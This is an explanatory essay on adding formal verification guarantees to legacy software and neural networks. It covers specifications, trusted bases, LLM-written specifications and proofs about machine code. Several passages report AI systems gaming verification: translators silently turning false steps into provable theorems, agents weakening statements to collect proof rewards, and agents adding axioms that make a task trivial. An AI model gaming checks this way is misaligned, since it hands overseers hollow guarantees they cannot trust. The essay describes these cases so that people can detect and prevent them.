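# Retrofitting formal guarantees onto systems that were never designed to be verified

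## Specifications, proofs and systems built without them

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that software meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the software must do. A successful proof yields a formal guarantee that the software has the stated property for every input and state the specification covers, including inputs nobody thought to test. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), formal verification protects a narrow set of critical components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorization systems, while the software around them ships unverified.

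A legacy system here means any system already in use that its builders did not design to be verified, whether it is forty years old or a month old. Retrofitting a guarantee means adding one to such a system without rebuilding all of it. Trained neural networks belong in this discussion too, because people build them into larger systems and want guarantees about those systems, even though nobody wrote the networks' working parts.

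The idea of proving programs correct is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing showed how to prove that a program computes factorials correctly. His work stayed obscure, and systematic methods did not appear until Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed them in 1967 and 1969, respectively.

### A function that limits a number to a range

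Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation {P} code {Q}, which is still standard, though the braces were originally placed differently. P, the precondition, is a condition on the values before the code runs, and Q, the postcondition, is a condition on the values afterwards. The expression means that if P holds at the start and the code finishes, then Q holds at the end. A program that loops for ever therefore satisfies every such statement, so termination needs its own proof.

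A music player might keep its volume between 0 and 100 with a function that limits a number x to the range from lo to hi and puts the answer in r.

```
if x < lo then r := lo
else if x > hi then r := hi
else r := x
```

A reasonable first specification is

{ lo ≤ hi }  code  { lo ≤ r ≤ hi }

A tester might set the limits to 0 and 10 and try x = 5, x = −3 and x = 12. The function returns 5, 0 and 10, which are all correct, and the three tests together run every line of it. But they only establish that the function works on those three inputs. If x, lo and hi are 32-bit whole numbers, there are 2^96 possible inputs, or about 8 × 10^28, and a computer trying a billion every second would need about 2.5 trillion years to test them all.

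A function can pass three tests and still fail on other inputs. Suppose the programmer had written the first comparison as x − lo < 0, which is equivalent in ordinary algebra. The three tests still pass. Now let x be 2,000,000,000, lo be −2,000,000,000 and hi be 2,100,000,000. The difference is 4,000,000,000, which is too big for a signed 32-bit number, and on a machine whose arithmetic wraps around it becomes −294,967,296. Because this is negative, the function returns lo, which is wrong by four billion. Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, a remark that Donaldson (2026) describes as famous and obvious in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*.

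A proof of the original function proceeds by cases. By Hoare's assignment rule, for Q to hold after r := e, Q with e substituted for r must hold beforehand.

- If x < lo, the code sets r to lo, so the proof needs lo ≤ lo ≤ hi. The left half is trivial. The right half is the precondition.
- If x is at least lo but greater than hi, the code sets r to hi, and the proof needs lo ≤ hi ≤ hi. The precondition supplies this too.
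- Otherwise the code sets r to x, and the proof needs lo ≤ x ≤ hi, which follows from the failure of both comparisons.

The three cases cover every input that meets the precondition. Without the precondition, the result can exceed the upper limit. With lo = 10, hi = 0 and x = 5, for example, the function returns 10. The triple does not cover that call, so the caller has to keep the limits in order.

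The argument assumed the meanings of "<" and ":=". The semantics of a program is the mathematical definition of what it computes, and every proof depends on one. The faulty version with x − lo < 0 can be proved correct using the unbounded integers of ordinary mathematics, but the proof does not hold on the 32-bit machine. Hoare's paper already lists three conventions for adding one to the largest number a machine can hold (there is no result, the number stays the same, or it returns to zero) and notes that a proof relying on one convention may not hold on hardware that follows another.

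The specification is also weak, because a function that ignores x and always returns lo satisfies it. To exclude that function, the postcondition must require that r = lo when x < lo, r = hi when x > hi, and r = x otherwise. Proving this longer postcondition, rather than the original narrower property, establishes full functional correctness, meaning that the output is the intended one in every case.

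Narrow properties are often the ones worth proving. Two examples are memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use, and the absence of crashes. Engineers can state both without knowing what the program is for, which helps when the people who knew that have left. In August 2026 Runtime Verification, a company that proves properties of software, reported a result of this kind for Binder, an Android driver that handles untrusted data on three billion devices. It proved that the part of the driver that decodes incoming bytes never panics (stops with a fatal error) on any input from an ordinary program. It did not prove that the driver decodes those bytes correctly, which would require a much longer specification.

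### What a proof leaves to trust

The proof above fits in a paragraph, but proofs about real software can run to many thousands of lines, and people make mistakes in long proofs. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker has verified every step. Designers try to keep checkers short enough for a person to read; *QED at Large* mentions one with fewer than 2,700 lines. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean are well-known systems for writing machine-checked proofs.

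If a checker verifies a proof, it doesn't matter where the proof came from. Language models now write many proofs, and Donaldson points out that a model's bad guess wastes time and computing power but cannot become an accepted proof, provided the checker works correctly.

That proviso belongs to what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. *QED at Large* divides this base into the mathematical models of parts such as the processor, the parts with no model at all (often the operating system), and the tools that check the proof. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for zero-knowledge cryptography, adds the statement of the theorem, because a checker will accept a proof even if the theorem is empty or misstated.

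Verified software can still have bugs in code that its proofs don't cover or that they assume is correct. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, along with a Lean proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent tested the library on 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but the program crashed when a file header listed a size of several exabytes, because nothing had been proved about the code that reads archive headers. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that runs underneath every Lean program. The runtime is part of the trusted base, the code that the proof assumes is correct, and the bug affected every version of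 Lean up to that point.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's proof checker was missing a check. An independent checker had also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug report. By October Lean shipped with a checker that has a machine-checked proof of consistency, which de Moura described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Such a proof can shrink the trusted base considerably, but what remains includes the compiler, the runtime and some set theory.

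A better checker cannot fix a wrong specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false step of arithmetic, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator wrote it in Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim can be proved. A more ordinary mismatch appears in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which reports on AI agents writing verified security software. An encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM had a defect because its specification did not match the published standard. The project relied on standard test data and human review to catch what the prover missed, which suggests that testing is still needed after the proof is done.

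### Refinement

Verification often means comparing a program with another program, or with an earlier, vaguer description of the same one. The relation that matters is refinement. A replacement refines a specification, or the part it replaces, when the original already allowed everything the replacement can do. For example, the three-line function refines the specification "return any number from lo to hi" because it picks one permitted answer each time. A function that returns a random number in the range does not refine the three-line function, because it can give answers that the three-line function never would.

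For a system that keeps state between operations, the proof starts by defining which concrete states correspond to which abstract ones. It then shows that whenever the two systems are in corresponding states and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract system can take a step that leaves them in corresponding states again. Refinements also chain together. In *seL4*, the account of a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, the C code refines a detailed design, which refines an abstract specification, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

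Hoare pointed out in 1969 that once a subroutine has a proved criterion of correctness, an engineer can replace it with any other subroutine that meets the same criterion without invalidating the proofs about the rest of the program.

### Software designed for proof

Some programs are far easier to verify than others, mostly because of choices made before any proof begins. The most obvious of these is size. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its builders estimated that their method was feasible up to about 10,000.

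Control flow matters nearly as much. Holzmann's *The Power of Ten* sets out ten rules for safety-critical C code at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and gives a reason for each. Programmers may not use recursion, because without it function calls can't form a cycle, and an analysis tool can work out the most stack memory the program can need. Every loop needs a fixed upper limit that a tool can confirm. Functions should fit on a sheet of paper, around 60 lines. The rules ban pointers to functions, since a tool may be unable to tell where such a call leads. They also discourage switches that include or omit code at compile time, because ten of them can produce 1,024 different programs, all of which need checking.

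Clear interfaces keep a proof local. If any function can alter a shared variable, a proof about that variable has to examine every function. Designers should also develop the specification alongside the code, so that they can still change the design when a proof turns out to be awkward.

Legacy systems tend to lack all of this. Donaldson, quoting a 1979 critique of verification, describes production software as "patches, ad hoc constructions, bandaids and tourniquets". Better tools or easier proofs can reduce the labour caused by size and tangled control flow, but if the specification is missing, somebody has to decide what the system was supposed to do. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, and Andrews and Zhang (2026) observe in *Formalizing CPython* that in practice "Python" means whatever its main implementation does. Still, a person wrote each function in that implementation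 for some reason, and names, comments and tests preserve part of that reason.

### Neural networks as arithmetic

A neural network is a function made of very simple arithmetic. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results along with a constant, and replaces the total by zero if it is negative. Units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Two units are enough to limit a number to the range from 0 to 1:

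r = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

When x is below 0, both terms are 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first term is nonzero, and it equals x. Above 1, the result is x − (x − 1), which is 1.

A person chose the weights in this example, but in practice they come from training, in which a program starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them little by little to reduce the error on a set of examples. Suppose training stops with −0.99 in front of the second term, where the exact answer is −1. The network is right to within 0.01 on every test between −2 and 2, but at x = 1,001 it returns 11. Its output has no upper limit, and someone who only ran the tests would have no reason to suspect this. The difference between the output of a neural component (a part of a system whose behaviour comes from trained weights) and that of its replacement is called the approximation error. A small error on the tested inputs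 does not bound the error elsewhere.

A network of this kind is exemplary code by Holzmann's standards, because it has no recursion or pointers and performs a fixed number of operations. Its semantics can be specified in full, including rounding if one models the machine's arithmetic. The same is true of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Donaldson notes that it computes the next token, or fragment of text, as a well-defined function of the weights and the preceding tokens. He and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL have begun a project, Keystone, to prove that the software that runs such models computes exactly that function. Such a proof would guarantee that the software runs the model faithfully, but not that the model's answers are good.

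The network's parts have no intended purpose. A programmer who wrote "if x > hi" meant something that a verifier can ask about, but nobody meant anything by −0.99. A large model has billions of such numbers, and a verifier can't learn what a given one is for by reading comments or asking a colleague.

### Ways to retrofit a guarantee

Engineers can add guarantees to a legacy system in several ways. They can write the missing specification and prove the existing code against it. They can leave the code unchanged and use a small verified kernel to limit the damage it can do. They can add boundary checks, which are run-time tests wherever data passes between a checked part and an unchecked one. They can move the code to a language that rules out memory errors, as Runtime Verification did with a C parser for video devices in which two memory bugs of the same class had appeared sixteen years apart.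 Or they can replace one component at a time with a checkable component, which is simple enough for people to prove things about, and show that the new component refines the old one.

People have tried versions of most of these on neural networks: proofs about the trained weights, runtime checks on the outputs, and readable programs that replace all or part of a network. The software methods depend, to different degrees, on parts that somebody wrote for a reason. Which of them still work on a neural component, whose parts nobody wrote?

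## Writing a specification after the system exists

When a legacy system has no specification, somebody has to work one out from the available tests and manuals, other programs that do the same job, and the running system.

### Where the missing specification comes from

Existing tests are the obvious place to start because each records an input and the expected answer. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, used tests to check specifications as well as code. They took 110 small programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and removed every precondition, postcondition and proof hint, leaving the code, comments and tests. Language models then wrote the missing parts. When Dafny checks a test, it uses the function's specification and ignores its body, so a vague specification fails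 the test even if the code is correct.

Suppose a function looks up a number in a sorted list and returns its position, or −1 if the number is absent. A model might write the postcondition "if the result is a position in the list, the number is at that position". For a list of four items, a result of 1,000 satisfies this because it is not a position in the list, so Dafny cannot prove that looking up an absent number gives −1, and the test fails. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, together and with up to eight rounds of repair, produced specifications and proofs that passed for 98.2% of the programs. But a specification can pass every test and still be wrong about cases nobody thought to test.

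A published standard is a better source where one exists, because its writers decided what the system should do, but it may not cover the whole system. For example, the published formal specification of Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on a sequence of commands, covers only the protocol's core. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, an article from the testing company Antithesis, uses it to illustrate how rarely such specifications are complete.

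When a standard leaves a question open, anyone can settle it by running a reference implementation, an existing program that people treat as the authority. But this makes the program's bugs as authoritative as the rest of its behaviour, and nobody can tell from the program which behaviour its programmers intended and which is an accident of how they wrote the code.

Engineers can also infer properties from runs of the program. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, recorded the values of variables at the start and end of each function and checked them against a list of candidate properties, such as x ≥ 0 or "this array is sorted". It reported the candidates that no run had contradicted. If nobody turned a music player's volume above 80 during the recorded runs, Daikon could report that the volume never exceeds 80.

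Every program should have some properties, such as memory safety and the absence of crashes, but these don't specify what a particular program is meant to do. For example, a decoder that returned an empty message for every input would never crash, but it wouldn't decode anything.

Users may also rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down. In 2010 a new version of the GNU C library changed the order in which memcpy copied bytes. The function still met the C standard, which permits any order because it forbids callers to copy between overlapping regions of memory. Adobe's Flash player had been copying between overlapping regions anyway, and the change broke its sound. Hyrum's law holds that if a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours. Whoever recovers a specification has to decide which of these behaviours to include. Leaving one out permits a replacement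 that breaks somebody's program, while including all of them forbids almost any change.

### Too strict or too loose

A precondition and a postcondition can each be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these four mistakes with another search problem. Given a sorted list and a number k, the program must return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent.

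| Mistake | Faulty specification | Case that exposes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each number must be larger than the one before | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is a valid list | The guarantee does not cover lists with repeats |
| Precondition too loose | The list must have the right length | 3, 2, 3 is not sorted | Correct code can fail to verify |
| Postcondition too strict | The result must be a position that holds k | For k = 24 the right answer is −1 | Correct code fails to verify |
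| Postcondition too loose | The result may be any position that holds k | Position 3 holds 20, but the first 20 is at position 1 | Wrong code can verify |

A precondition that is too strict or a postcondition that is too loose is easy to miss because the proof still succeeds. A failed proof would at least give someone a reason to reread the specification.

To find out how often language models make these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked for specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete cases. The cases came from the site's official tests and from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%,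 while three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

Stronger models have appeared since the study. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 76.6% when the graders used only cases that a specification should accept, but about a quarter of the specifications that passed were too loose. The model could also often solve problems that it could not specify. Among 187 problems where its specification was wrong and the researchers could compare its code, it wrote a correct Python program for 153. *VeriContest* (2026), another benchmark built from competition problems, found a similar gap. The strongest model it tested scored 97.51% on writing code and 57.16% on writing specifications.

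### Guarantees with nothing in them

A precondition can be so strict that no input meets it. The false claim "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", which an AI translator turned into a provable theorem, is an example from Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*. Over the real numbers, the claim is easy to refute. The only x with 3^x = 5 is about 1.465, and for that x

3^(x+2) = 3^2 × 3^x = 9 × 5 = 45

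The translator, a model called Kimina, made x a natural number instead. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5. The theorem "if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51" therefore has no counterexample and is true, as is "if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 1,000". Logicians call such statements vacuous. When Kimina received the correct version of the step, with 45 in place of 51, it declared x to be a real number.

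Cornish and colleagues tested whether AI translators silently correct errors when they write mathematical reasoning in Lean. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and used a language model to make a false version of each step. Eight AI translators wrote the true and false versions in Lean, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had silently corrected the error. All four specialised translators did this often. One of them, Goedel, was the best at translating true steps but also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. The researchers suggest that these corrections are a side effect of training it to produce provable statements. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, made fewer.

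Software guarantees can also be empty for the simpler reason that nobody wrote a postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model writes and verifies a program in Dafny before software translates it into Python. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 164 short problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answer was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the accompanying specification file.

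The method's prompt probably explains much of this, because its example has no postcondition and checks the expected answers only with run-time tests. The 1.9% also comes from a strict measure, since a postcondition can be meaningful without mentioning the specification file. Even so, at most 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition to prove.

The same researchers then tried their own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. Of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs, 124 (11.5%) still failed hidden tests. On a second set of problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Faulty tests or errors in the translation to Rust could account for some of these failures, but a postcondition can also refer to a definition that is too weak.

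*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a generated postcondition that is too weak. The function should return a shortest list from a collection, but the postcondition only requires the result to have the minimum length, and does not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still satisfy the postcondition.

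One study examined 7,081 specifications that language models had written and Verus had accepted. It looked for vacuous conditions, tried concrete inputs and outputs, and compared each specification with a reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks, while 53.5% were flagged and the rest were inconclusive. More than half of the flags rest only on a failed attempt to prove that two specifications agree, so some of the flagged specifications may be fine. A higher acceptance rate also need not mean better specifications. With GPT-4o, Verus accepted more output from the AutoVerus workflow than from its rival StarVerus (77.0% against 73.4%), but AutoVerus passed the check for postconditions that are always true less often (87.4% against 99.6%). Tolmach and Klaus note that agents have an incentive to produce such results, because an agent rewarded for completing proofs can earn the reward by weakening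 the statement it has to prove.

### Models of the wrong system

For a system of many interacting machines or threads, the specification is often a model, which consists of variables and rules for how they may change in one step. TLA+ is a widely used language for such models. A program called a model checker explores the states a model can reach and reports any that break a stated property. The checker's results apply to the real system only if the model matches the code.

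*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI-written specifications match existing systems. An AI system receives the source code of one of eleven systems and writes a TLA+ model of it. The systems range from a simple lock in an operating system to Etcd and ZooKeeper, which coordinate groups of servers. Automatic tools then check the model's syntax, whether it runs, whether it conforms to the code, and whether it satisfies the safety and progress properties expected of the system. The benchmark tests conformance by running the real system with added logging and checking whether the model allows the changes in the log.

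The benchmark's developers later reran it on newer language models and described the results in *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, an article for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers. Syntax scores were near 100%, but the leading models averaged around 46% on conformance and 41% on the expected properties. Claude's specification of Etcd, which uses Raft, was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper, with few of Etcd's own details.

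A specification written for an existing system can differ from the code in small details, as Claude Sonnet's TLA+ model of ZooKeeper's leader election did. In ZooKeeper, each server keeps one vote per sender, so a new vote replaces the sender's old one. The model kept every vote in a set. If server A votes for B and then changes to C, the model holds both votes, which can cause errors in any later rule that counts votes. The model also refused messages from a later election round than the server's own. The real code moves the server to the later round and then accepts the message, which happens in every election.

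These scores are for language models working without tools. The developers found that coding agents, which can explore a code base and run programs, do considerably better, and their own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and properties. In *Specula* (2026), the agent found 62 bugs, while two simpler agents found 2 and 3. The simpler agents also left out details of the code and then reported violations that those details prevent. Even full marks cover only what happened during the recorded runs, because the log contains nothing else. In one run of the benchmark, a lock operation never occurred, so the model's version of it was not checked.

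### Checking a recovered specification

The most direct way to catch a faulty specification is to have someone who knows the system read it. Language models are a weaker substitute. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to review 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. Specifications that people already trust are also worth reviewing. Wang and colleagues screened the 762 reference specifications in their study, selected 61 for review, and judged that 36 of those were probably defective. After one of these was repaired, it agreed with 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had disagreed with it.

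Mechanical translation leaves less room for error. Engineers write a translator with a fixed rule for each construct in the programming language, instead of asking a language model to describe the code in a prover's language. Tolmach and Klaus note that fixing a faulty rule then repairs every translation that used it. However, the translator becomes part of the trusted base unless somebody proves it correct. Hax translates a subset of Rust for the prover F* in 35 phases, and *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies places where the result differs in meaning from the Rust code in ways that matter for security.

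If a model of a program can itself run, engineers can compare it with the original through differential testing. They generate millions of inputs, run both on them, and investigate any disagreement. This cannot prove that the two are equivalent, but it takes little effort and needs no separate list of right answers. It cannot reveal a bug that was copied from the code into the model, because both will give the same wrong result.

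An engineer can test a specification by planting bugs in the code and checking that the proof then fails. Suppose a function limits x to the range from lo to hi, and the engineer changes it to return lo when x is above hi. The result r still satisfies the postcondition lo ≤ r ≤ hi, so the verifier accepts the broken function. This shows that the postcondition is too loose.

The same method can measure how well a set of tests catches bad specifications. Wang and colleagues made 943 specifications slightly stricter or looser in known ways and ran their tests on each. The tests caught 81.8% of them, but none of the 72 postconditions that had become too strict. The researchers had kept only altered specifications that the existing program still satisfied, and the tests' expected answers came from a reference program that presumably behaved the same way. The stricter postconditions described what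 the code happened to do, so no example of its behaviour could show that they were too strict. The same problem can arise with any specification recovered from running code.

### Bugs in verified systems

Even specialists who write the specification, code and proof together can leave gaps between them. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or produced incorrect results (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

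The bugs were at the boundaries of the verified code, in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the distributed protocols, which the proofs covered, and found none. A specification can promise too little or too much, according to MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, which give the example of whether a system should carry out a request at most once.

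More recent software has the same pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. Verified libraries can still have good records. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that HACL*, with about 135,000 lines of generated code, has had several bugs in nine years of use.

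Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property they proved and the thing they proved it about. A proof is harder to check than a bug report, which describes one failure that anyone can reproduce. The proof makes a claim about every case, and a mistake in any of its definitions can undo it. Readers used to rely on the reputations of the few researchers in the field and on years of peer review. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, which is far too much for that kind of scrutiny.

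He therefore wants each claim to come with an account of what is proven, what is trusted and what is neither. For the compression library lean-zip, the account would list the theorem about restoring compressed data as proven, the Lean runtime as trusted, and the code that reads archive headers as neither.

### What counts as a pedestrian

Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, whose requirements engineers can define. A user interface is like the seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. People often train a neural network because the task has no formula.

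An emergency braking system might use a neural network to decide whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. An image 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 1.8 million whole numbers from 0 to 255. A complete specification would be a formula that is true of exactly the lists that show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one. A rule about upright shapes with two legs would miss a person in a wheelchair or half hidden by a van, and would include a footballer on a poster. The difficulty comes from the task, so a hand-written program would have no complete specification either.

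The sources that help specify ordinary legacy software are of little use for a pedestrian detector. Labelled images serve as tests, and machine-learning engineers often treat them as the specification, but they specify the output only for a finite set of images, which may be unrepresentative or mislabelled. Traffic law uses the word "pedestrian" but doesn't define it in terms of pixels. A person looking at the image could serve as the reference implementation, but a prover cannot reason about a person's judgement.

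One way round the problem is to specify the car's behaviour instead of the network's. "While moving, the car stays at least two metres from any obstacle" involves only positions, speeds and times, all of which have mathematical definitions. Engineers can then work out what the network must detect. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, stopping takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. If the system takes half a second to react, the car covers another 10 metres first. The two-metre gap brings the total to 37 metres, so the network must detect a stationary obstacle in the car's path before the car gets any closer than that. The network can still meet this requirement if it misclassifies a pedestrian as a cyclist or fails to detect somebody 200 metres ahead.

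The new requirement is much easier to state, but it concerns objects on a road, and the network receives pixels. A proof about the whole car still needs assumptions about how roads, weather and cameras produce images, and about how everyone else on the road behaves. If the proof allows other drivers to do anything, a collision is always possible and the safety property is false. If it assumes too much about them, the guarantee leaves out situations the car will meet, as it would with a strict precondition.

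A specification can also score how well each drive meets a requirement, rather than marking the drive as safe or unsafe. The score could be, for example, the smallest gap during the drive minus two metres. A score of 0.5 means the car kept half a metre more than required, and a score of −1 means it came within a metre of something. Engineers can search for dangerous situations by looking for conditions that lower the score. They can also rank several requirements, so that avoiding a collision takes priority over staying in lane.

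When nobody can write the requirement, software can try to infer it from data or from demonstrations by human drivers. An inferred requirement can be useful for a perception component even if it is inexact or unreadable. It has the same weakness as Daikon's invariants, because it describes only the recorded drives.

A few properties of the network can be specified without defining a pedestrian. The best known is local robustness, which requires that small changes to the pixels of a given image do not change the answer. Local robustness does not ensure that the answer is correct, because a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies it for every image.

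## Proving properties of existing code as it stands

Engineers who have a specification can try to prove that the existing program meets it, without changing any code. They have to choose whether to reason about the source code that people write or the machine code (the binary) that a compiler produces from it for the processor to run.

Many proofs are about source code, but processors run the machine code compiled from it. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used AI agents to prove memory safety for parts of an existing compression library written in C. The work also exposed undefined behaviour, an operation for which the C standard permits any result. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), which covers the cryptographic library SymCrypt, includes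 the Rust compiler in its trusted base, along with the parts that generate code for x86 and ARM processors. If the compiler mistranslates a line, the program can misbehave even though the theorem about its source is true.

A proof about the binary avoids this problem, because it concerns the instructions that the processor runs.

### A theorem about machine code

The function that limits x to the range from lo to hi might compile to seven instructions on a 32-bit processor that uses RISC-V, an open processor design. The caller puts x, lo and hi in a0, a1 and a2, three of the registers where the processor keeps numbers, and expects the answer in a0.

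```
       blt  a0, a1, low     if x < lo, jump to "low"
       blt  a2, a0, high    if hi < x, jump to "high"
       ret                  return, leaving x in a0
low:   mv   a0, a1          copy lo into a0
       ret
high:  mv   a0, a2          copy hi into a0
       ret
```

A proof needs a semantics of the processor, which defines the machine's state and how each instruction changes it. The state consists of the registers, the memory and the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. The first instruction changes only the program counter, which becomes the address of "low" if a0 is less than a1 and otherwise advances by four bytes.

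The theorem is that if the memory holds these seven instructions, the program counter points at the first of them and lo ≤ hi, then the machine returns to the caller with lo ≤ a0 ≤ hi. The proof follows the three paths through the code, as the proof of the source did, but uses the processor's arithmetic. The semantics defines subtraction to wrap around, so if the faulty test x − lo < 0 compiles to a subtraction, the theorem is false. For example, with x = −2,000,000,000 and lo = 2,000,000,000, the function returns x, which is below lo.

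A C compiler could also turn x − lo < 0 into the direct comparison x < lo, since the C standard lets it assume that signed arithmetic never overflows. The resulting binary would be provably correct even though the source is wrong.

A loop that reads a file one byte at a time might run millions of times, so checking every pass in a proof is impractical. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that each pass preserves. Suppose a loop starts with i = 0 and, until i = n, reads position i of an n-byte buffer and adds 1 to i. The invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The loop reads a byte only when i ≠ n, so 0 ≤ i < n and the read is inside the buffer. Someone has to come up with the invariant, and for a real parser it may involve dozens of variables.

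Programs also request memory, input and termination from the operating system, so the semantics has to include a process model, which defines how the system may respond. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a model for Linux on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. The accompanying proof covers a small program from the request that starts it to its exit, including the C library's start-up code, memory allocation, input and output. It assumes that the processor is the one in the developers' test machine, that every request for memory succeeds and that nothing outside interferes. The theorem still holds if the program crashes during start-up, before reaching the main function.

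### Agents and the checker

AI agents now write most of these proofs. An agent proposes a proof, the checker reports any step that fails, and the agent tries again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected this arrangement to transform the economics of verification.

A machine-checked proof is only useful if the checker checks the right theorem. Lean lets a file define its own notation, write programs that generate proofs, and add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, warns that a file can therefore compile without proving the intended statement. For example, an agent could add an axiom that makes its task trivial. The service's strict mode compares the agent's file with a separate file containing the statement to prove, and rejects all axioms except three standard ones. Even this mode assumes that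 everything in Lean's working environment went through the proof checker in the normal way, so it doesn't stop a file from using Lean's programming features to add an unchecked result, though slower tools do more to prevent this.

### What replaces the compiler in the trusted base

The trusted base for a proof about a binary includes the processor semantics and the process model instead of the compiler. If the semantics is wrong about even one instruction, the proof may not hold on the real processor.

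This is usually a good trade. Thousands of programs can share one semantics, so people have many chances to find a mistake in it. RISC-V has an official semantics, maintained by its standards body. Leip adds that a model of machine code can be simpler than a model of a programming language, and that it covers programs in any language, including hand-written assembly. The binary also contains code that a source-level proof may leave out, such as the shim code in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs. A theorem about a complete binary covers any such code inside it, but still relies on assumptions about the operating system.

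*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) applies this approach to an operating system. It reports a proof about the binary of xv6, a small teaching kernel, running on a model of a computer with eight processor cores, a disk and other devices. The theorem covers every order in which these components can act and power cuts can occur. The trusted base consists of Rocq's proof checker and the computer model; it excludes the compiler.

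Some processors are much harder to model than others. Leip compares two versions of strcmp, a C function that tells whether two pieces of text are equal. The RISC-V version in musl, a small C library, has 14 instructions and 4 branches. The version that glibc, the usual C library on Linux, selected for the test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and uses special instructions that process many bytes at once. The proof has to cover this function because glibc calls it before the program's own code begins.

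A semantics also leaves out anything its writers chose not to model. Cryptographic code, for example, can reveal a secret key through the time it takes to run. An ordinary semantics describes the values an instruction computes but not how long it takes, so a proof based on one doesn't rule out such leaks. The SymCrypt project's proofs don't cover timing leaks, and the project tests compiled binaries for them instead.

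### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

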